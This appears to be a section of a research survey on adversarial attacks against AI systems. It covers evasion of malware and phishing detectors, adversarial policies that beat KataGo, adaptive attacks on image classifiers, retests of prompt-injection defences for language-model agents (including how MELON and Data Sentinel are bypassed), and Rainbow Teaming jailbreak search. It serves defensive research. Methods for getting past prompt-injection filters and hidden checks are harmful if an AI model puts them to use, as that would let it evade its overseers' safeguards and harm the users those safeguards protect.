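
*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real evasion is mostly simpler than academic research assumes. Hyrum Anderson, who led the reinforcement learning study, and Fabio Pierazzi co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from people who had built academic attacks.

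Researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority simply differed from anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

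In many products, the learned model is also only one of several parts. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the first are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The filter's response is delayed and combines several layers, which makes it hard for a spammer to learn from each attempt, and a search like EvadeML would have trouble getting the score it needs.

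The resources an attack needs also matter, and researchers usually measure them by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their own expertise. The winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so fewer queries did not mean less time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

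This is good evidence that attackers often succeed by simple means, but weaker evidence that they never use sophisticated ones. The phishing pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain. An attacker who used gradients well could make the detector confidently wrong, and that page would not be in the sample. An incident database also omits any evasion that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their slides, where they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

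Researchers who study network intrusion detectors have largely questioned how practical adversarial attacks are. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that much earlier work ignored how deployed models change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see such a detector's gradients nor query it freely, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. It considers the most practical attack to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

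An attacker may be able to find the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, instead of using the gradient-guided swaps of Greedy Coordinate Gradient. EvadeML did not need gradients either. Gradients make the search more efficient, but a defender who dismisses a weakness because researchers found it with gradients may still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses random changes.

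Pierazzi and colleagues suggested in 2019 that if software can produce an evasive app in minutes, one skilled group could sell the service to many criminals, who would not need to understand it. The high cost of developing an attack would then be less of an obstacle. They showed that such a service was technically feasible, but did not show that anyone was running one.

Anyone defending a product today has strong reason to deal with simple evasion first. Random changes did almost as well as a trained agent in Anderson's experiment, and decades-old tricks still worked on a commercial phishing detector. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Such a defence makes attacks harder, but it should not be considered secure against someone willing to put in more effort.

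## Beating a superhuman Go program: the attacks on KataGo

Reinforcement learning hardly did better than random changes in the malware experiment by Anderson and colleagues, but it did far better against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) asked whether a weak player could defeat a program that outplays every human by training only to beat it. They call such a player's strategy an *adversarial policy*.

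Researchers had good reason to expect attacks on KataGo to fail. It had learned Go from about 57 million games against itself, which should have exposed and corrected any easy weakness. In theory, an idealised form of self-play even leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Real self-play, however, mostly corrects mistakes that come up often. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that arises in one in 100,000 of its self-play games. Correcting the mistake would raise its win rate across all those games by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent who can force that kind of position at will could win nearly every game.

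### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead through promising moves and likely replies, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Each *visit* adds roughly one position to this search. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

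### Training a player to beat it

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to read its weights. This is less than a real attacker would have, since anyone can download KataGo. The training worked as follows:

1. They froze the victim, so that KataGo learned nothing from the games.
2. A much smaller network, with random weights at the start, played against it and received a reward for winning. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
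3. The adversary also searched ahead. Wherever it was KataGo's turn, the search took a reply from KataGo's own network. An ordinary search would have assumed that KataGo plays like the adversary.
4. The first victim was an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. After it reached the strongest one, the researchers raised the victim's search in steps to 131,072 visits.

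A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attack won by getting KataGo to pass while it was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own. The researchers had switched off the features meant for human customs, and KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. This counts against some observers' suspicion that KataGo was only following the human custom of passing once a game is clearly decided.

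They then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost every game against this version. The patch also created a new weakness, because in some positions passing is the best move. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a different and much stronger attack.

This second adversary won all 1,000 games against the original, unpatched KataGo without search, and 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far more than it needs to be superhuman. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo used one million visits and 72% when it used ten million, though these figures are rough because each comes from only 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defence, because KataGo still lost most games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

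Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Some of the same researchers later put the figure at 10%, because they assumed that KataGo's training took more computation. The adversary's training took the equivalent of 2,223 days, or about six years, on one standard graphics processor, which is a small amount only in comparison with KataGo's training.

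The adversary was still weak at Go. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Without these checks, the experiment might only have shown a way to train a strong player with less compute.

### The cyclic attack

The winning strategy starts with the adversary forming a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the stones in the middle, but it usually keeps predicting a win with over 99% confidence. Often that prediction changes only one move before KataGo loses the whole ring, and therefore the game.

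David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts a group's empty neighbouring points by passing information from stone to stone. If the group forms a ring, the information would circle back and the network would count the same points twice, making the group look safer than it is. Changing a single stone to break the ring greatly altered KataGo's evaluation, even when the change barely affected the game. This fits Wu's explanation and shows that the ring shape matters, but it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

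Go programmers already knew of other weaknesses, such as rare openings and long diagonal chases. Wu also knew that programs misjudge rings, but rings are rare in normal play, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce them reliably. A defender who had tested KataGo against ever stronger players would have had to add a novice to the threat model, so the cyclic attack is a new class of attack on Go programs by the test used earlier in this report. The training method was less new, because Adam Gleave and others had trained adversaries against simulated humanoids in 2020. Those victims played below human level, though, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill.

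People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the public server KGS. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Pelrine also beat another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, cyclic attacks also work on ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it was still predicting KataGo's replies. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to a new opponent.

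### Three defences

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. Within months the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further and raised its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of Wu's repair and two other defences. Each row below gives one adversary's results. The last column includes all of that adversary's earlier training.

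| Defence | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Training cost relative to victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| Chosen positions (December 2023) | gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Chosen positions (December 2023) | cyclic | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Chosen positions (May 2024) | cyclic | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
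| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from the last round | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Different architecture | cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) explains the *gift attack*, which involves no ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason, planning to recapture. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives.

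Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 cyclic adversary for another 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the victim. After that, it won 75% of games.

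Wang and colleagues had thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo take too much computation to exploit. These figures give little support to that idea. In 2023, an attack needed 1,155 extra processor-days to win 47% of its games against a network with five months of such training. The 2024 attack built on that work and won more often with a quarter of the additional computation, against a network with well over a year of such training. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison is not exact.

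Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training a defender against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against that defender. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier adversaries in most games if it used a little search. It still often lost to the last round's adversary. Another adversary, trained without access to the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 visits per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks harder.

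The defensive training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the final defender. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, which limited how many attacks the defender could learn from.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans.

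The original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retraining alone took almost three quarters as much compute as training the transformer. The attack shows that a Go program can have the flaw without using convolution, though a much larger transformer might still avoid it.

### What could cause the flaw

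Convolution is unlikely to be the main cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that faces only opponents that play as it does may never learn to exploit its own mistakes. *Beyond the Board* also mentions the strategic structure of Go as a possible cause. The transformer experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the transformer also learned by self-play. A better test would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents, which Tseng and colleagues propose but did not try.

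Later work outside Go suggests that self-play leaves weaknesses in other games too. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents in small games, mostly simplified poker, and let an attacker remove some of their available moves. In the poker games, removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover. Unlike a Go player, however, this attacker can change which moves its opponent is allowed to make.

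*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had agents alternately revise attacks on a humanoid robot and defences against them. When a defence limited how fast the robot's reported position could change, a later attack falsified the position slowly enough to stay under the limit. Thirty of 40 attacks stopped the undefended robot from completing its task. With defences, the robot succeeded in only 11 of 90 runs against those 30 attacks. It also failed in 16 of 30 runs against the attacks that had been harmless to the undefended robot, so some defences may have caused failures themselves.

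### From a board game to open systems

Every defence of KataGo failed against a new adversary, even though Go should be easy to defend. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, the rules are exact, and KataGo is much further above human level than most AI systems are at their tasks. These failures are strong evidence that superhuman average performance does not guarantee safety from simple exploits. They also support testing defences with adaptive attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did for language models.

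Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in more open settings. This is plausible, because those settings offer more ways to attack and nobody can list them all. But the adversary, like EvadeML, could practise in private on a victim that never changed, and it did so for about a million games. The owner of an online service can limit such practice. Tseng and colleagues suggested defences that adapt during an attack, but did not test any.

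Such limits help less if the attacker can practise on a similar system. FineArt's code is not public, yet people beat it with a strategy researchers had found by attacking KataGo. The results for Go may not carry over to systems trained in other ways, since all the programs tested probably share the same basic training method. They also don't show how current Go programs would fare, because the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when the KataGo project was already releasing larger ones.

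Exact rules also help the defender learn from an attack. Wu could collect the games KataGo lost, find the positions it misjudged and train on them. The owner of a language model or a malware detector may never find out that an attack succeeded, and so may have no example to train on.

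## Adaptive attacks: twelve published defences retested

Each repair to KataGo stopped the attacks its developers knew about and then failed against a new one. Defences for image classifiers had gone through the same cycle for years. Researchers would publish a defence that had survived every attack they tried, and others would break it with an *adaptive attack*, designed against that defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that published defences for language models failed in the same way.

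### How small changes add up

An *adversarial example* is an input with small changes that make a model misclassify it, like the altered cat picture described earlier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple rule for how far such changes can move a linear classifier. If the classifier adds up n features with weights of average size m, and an attacker shifts every feature by ε in the harmful direction, the score moves by

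ε × m × n

With 1,000 features, weights of 0.01 and shifts of 0.1 that all push the score the same way, the score moves by 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.0. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.03. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked neural networks by computing the gradient of the error once and shifting every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increased the error. One network misread 89.4% of the handwritten digits they altered this way. Training on digits with random noise reduced that share only to 86.2%, while training on the altered digits reduced it to 17.9%.

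*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its altered version crosses many regions, each with its own linear rule, so linearity cannot be the whole explanation. The 2014 paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, often works anyway because the gradient only has to point roughly the right way.

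*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) improves on this attack by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is its true label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gets the picture more wrong. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss for each pixel, and "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down. The step size is α. If a pixel leaves its permitted range, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, may change by at most 0.03, and each step pushes it up by 0.01. It reaches 0.53 after three steps, and the projection then keeps it there.

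*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD for defence as well. During training, PGD looks for the most damaging permitted change to each picture, and the network then learns from the altered pictures. The trained network classified 46% of pictures correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. That is modest compared with the 95% or so that ordinary networks reach on unaltered pictures, but it has held up better than the more impressive results of many rival defences.

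### Defences that passed weaker tests

Some researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors. One was a network for handwritten digits with an extra label for adversarial pictures. It detected 98.5% of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner had prepared against an unprotected network. When they aimed the same attack algorithm at the protected network, it succeeded every time, with changes to the pictures that were on average only 10% larger than those needed for the unprotected one.

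They broke the other nine too, usually by writing a new loss function that scored the attack on fooling both the classifier and the detector. The detectors had learned to recognise traces of particular attacks, much as Anderson's retrained malware classifier may have learned to recognise the editing software.

Other defences made the gradient useless. Suppose the cat classifier rounds its score to one decimal place. A tiny change to one pixel no longer changes the score, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the weights are unchanged, and the altered picture from the opening example still gets the wrong label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on some form of this effect. They broke six completely and one partly.

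One technique from Athalye and colleagues works on defences that clean up a picture before classifying it. The attack runs the real cleaning step, but computes the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged. Since cleaning changes a picture only slightly, the result is usually accurate enough. Against defences that make random changes, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding the gradient. One is that an attack without access to the gradient does better than an attack with access. Another is that an attack with no limit on the size of its changes sometimes fails.

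By 2020, nearly all defence papers included some adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences and broke all of them anyway. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to a picture can alter which signals are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture. The developers had claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack, and this attack reduced it to 0.16%. Another defence used so much randomness that it misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the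 time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three of these studies and the one from 2025. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a small group of very skilled attackers, and a defence they have not examined may never have had a comparable test.

### A standard minimum: AutoAttack

PGD can fail because of poorly chosen settings, such as steps that are too large or too few, and a weak defence then looks strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, a test that combines four attacks, none of which needs tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best picture found so far. The third also uses gradients, and the fourth uses only the model's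 outputs.

One of the PGD versions uses a new loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change any of the model's decisions, but it can make the usual loss so flat that the gradient rounds to zero. The new loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor of 1,000 cancels out.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. The two positions are largely compatible. AutoAttack finds common mistakes with little effort, but someone still has to work out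 how to get around a defence with an unusual component, although AI agents have begun to write attack algorithms too.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. As Nasr and colleagues describe it, developers of defences mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose search with a small budget. The twelve defences they retested belong to four families:

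- Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. A third, RPO, uses gradients to find a protective instruction. Sander Schulhoff, who published Prompt Sandwiching, co-wrote the retest.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
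- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) use a separate model to label text as safe or unsafe.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed. They used reinforcement learning against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, and also tried a gradient search on RPO. Against the other eight they used the evolutionary search described earlier. More than 500 people also attacked agents in a contest.

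Nasr and colleagues tested these eight in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email, messages and travel bookings. Each of the 80 scenarios paired a user's task with a harmful one that the attacker wanted the agent to carry out. The search was limited to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares the search with a fixed attack text that comes with AgentDojo. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

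| Defence | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks on their model succeeded 2% of the time, close to the 5% that Nasr and colleagues measured with the fixed text. The developers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model on which the fixed text succeeded in 35% of scenarios and the search in all of them. Their training therefore reduced the success rate of the fixed text, a known attack, from 35% to 5%, but reduced the search's only from 100% to 96%, although the search needed more tries.

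The attacks in the other tests did about as well. Reinforcement learning got past RPO in 98% of cases, and the gradient search did so in 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, often by imitating the developer's instructions to the model.

The secret-knowledge defences failed because an attacker could pass the hidden check. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the data. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the data must have caused them, so MELON raises an alarm. Without any information about how MELON works, the search got past it in 76% of scenarios on Llama. With a full description, the search soon found texts with instructions to take the harmful action only when the agent was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

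Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The attack redefined the model's task instead of giving explicit commands. The model still repeated the word, but then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

### People against the search

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for attacks on 40 challenges. Contestants did not know which agents had a defence, but they recorded 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

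This comparison favours the people. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once, and its results vary considerably between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. The result shows that a crowd finds attacks that one run of a program misses, but it is weak evidence that a typical expert is better than the program.

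The contest also shows that a success rate can be a poor measure of a defence. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. But with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard running and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped contestants, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practised.

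### How far the result reaches

The typical successful search against the defences in the table needed fewer than 50 queries, so it is a weak objection that few real attackers have the budget Nasr and colleagues assumed. The attackers' access to information matters more. The search had access to the agent's replies and, against filters, the filter's confidence score, but a stranger who emails somebody else's assistant sees neither. The stranger could still practise on a private copy of any of the four filters except Model Armor, which is proprietary.

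The figures also can't be used to rank the defences, because each retest mostly followed the developers' own procedure, and these procedures define success differently. An attack on StruQ succeeds if the model prints a certain phrase, while an attack in AgentDojo succeeds if the agent carries out a harmful task. PIGuard looks strongest in the table, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence, so it may have blocked attacks partly by blocking a lot of content, harmful or not.

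The tests on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini somewhat weaken the claim that prompting defences add no robustness. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence but in only 47% with Spotlighting. That is a large gap across 80 scenarios, although each figure comes from a single run. Spotlighting had no comparable effect on the other three models, so the result is better evidence about GPT-5 Mini than about Spotlighting in general. The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested only with that text could have concluded that any defence worked perfectly.

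Nasr and colleagues also left out an important group, *plan-then-execute* defences, in which the agent decides on its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted text. A malicious email then cannot add a step to the plan, so most of the attacks in these scenarios would have been certain to fail. These defences suit fewer tasks, because an agent can't plan ahead if the user asks it to do whatever the next email requests. The twelve failures show that defences are weak when they rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, but they are not evidence against plan-then-execute defences.

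### What a proof can add

Showing that a defence is secure means ruling out every attack, because a single success breaks it. The k-Winners-Take-All paper ran its attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, and its best network still classified half of the pictures correctly. That result was weak evidence that the network would withstand attacks nobody had yet designed.

*Certified robustness* replaces the search with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and output the most common label. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap. Only a limited share of the votes can change, so a large enough majority is safe.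 The answer stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes.

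The proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it applies to networks of any size, but the protected area is small. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method gave correct and certified answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, and for only 12% at a radius of 3. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The noise also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the network certified at radius 3 classified only 44% of them correctly.

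A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. It relies on votes estimated from a sample, so it holds with very high probability rather than certainty. It does not cover changes above the radius, even ones a person would barely notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that got past certified defences. Such an attack shows that the certified property can differ from the one users care about, though it does not refute the mathematics.

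The gap is wider for language models. A prompt injection can be a whole new paragraph, so a guarantee about small input changes would not cover it. Guarantees that limit an agent's actions, as in plan-then-execute defences, look more promising.

### How defence developers responded in 2026

Several papers from 2026 include adaptive attacks on their own defences or on earlier ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven earlier defences, among them Spotlighting, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On a small open model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Adaptive attacks again succeeded more often than fixed ones, as Nasr found, but the effect was smaller. Many of the defences are the same in both studies, so weaker attacks are a likely reason, although a small model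 may also be less able to carry out an attacker's instructions.

Developers who attack their own work still have to decide how hard to try. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of the model, which is a demanding standard. *MINE* (2026) tests a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents, using an attack designed with full knowledge of the filter. The attack plants two passages on the document's topic, one near each end, so that one might get through. It succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of questions and 23.20% on a version with longer documents. This test is more informative than a list of old attacks, but it tries only one attack idea, from the people who built the filter, and the thirteen defences of 2020 had mostly passed tests of that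 kind.

Moving the decision out of the model seems to help more. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an agent that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent random draws, this result would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 5,000 would succeed, but attackers don't draw at random, so the figure isn't a guarantee. Checking a reply for a known secret is also much easier than judging whether an email or a payment is what the user wanted.

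It is less clear whether code can reliably control an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defences that rely on this, including CaMeL, a plan-then-execute system. The attacker knows the rules and tries to falsify the labels that record where data came from, or to persuade the user to approve a harmful action. If the defences hold, that would be a good reason to prefer them to the kind that Nasr and colleagues broke.

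Newer models resist attacks better, but how much better depends on the attacker's budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack a range of models. Attacks on the most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon itself, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% at the full budget. A developer who stopped testing at 150 queries would have missed more than half of the successful attacks.

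## Searching for attacks that differ from one another: Rainbow Teaming

Giving a search more attempts helps only if the extra attempts find something new. They often don't when the search is rewarded only for success, because once it has found an attack that works, the surest way to earn more reward is to produce slight variations of it.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, when they used one language model to test another. The target was a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model. Gopher itself wrote the questions, and a smaller model classified the replies as offensive or not. When prompted only for a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher produced half a million, and 3.7% of them, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply.

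The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward Gopher for drawing offensive replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier way of writing. With a weak penalty, the share of questions that drew offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of all the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had led Gopher to repeatedly ask the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, because that question tended to draw offensive replies. Fixing the chatbot's answers to that one question might remove most of those failures. Stronger penalties kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them drew offensive replies.

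### An archive with room for every kind of attack

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) finds jailbreaks with *quality-diversity search*, which looks for a varied set of good solutions instead of a single best one. It stores the jailbreaks in an archive, a grid with ten kinds of risk (such as fraud or self-harm) along one axis and ten styles of attack (such as role play or misspelling) along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

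Three language models do the work, as *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later extension of the method, describes. A *mutator* rewrites prompts, the target answers them, and a judge compares the answers. Each round has five steps:

1. The search picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for. It favours cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. The mutator rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk and then to fit its style.
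3. The search discards the result if its wording is too close to the original. This removes about 24% of the rewritten prompts.
4. The target answers the new prompt. The judge compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell.
5. If the judge finds the new answer more harmful, the new prompt takes over the cell. Otherwise the old one stays.

Rainbow Teaming compares a new prompt only with the one stored in the same cell, so an excellent role-play attack about fraud cannot replace a mediocre misspelling attack about self-harm. AFL's queue of inputs protects variety in a similar way. The stored prompts also give the search useful starting points, because a trick that works for one crime often works for another after small changes. The search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues wrote every prompt from scratch or mutated prompts only within their own cells.

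Success rate alone can mislead. Suppose two searches each make 1,000 attempts on a 10-by-10 archive. One makes all its attempts in three cells and succeeds 900 times, so it has a success rate of 90% but covers only 3% of the archive. The other succeeds only 300 times, a rate of 30%, but its successes cover 80 cells, or 80% of the archive. A developer would learn far more about the target from the second search.

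Samvelyan and colleagues define success rate as the share of stored prompts that work, so it is closer to coverage in this example. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. About half of the prompts also worked on another model, but the share varied widely. Prompts found on Llama 3 8B worked 66% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while those found on Mistral 7B worked 1% of the time on Llama 2 7B.

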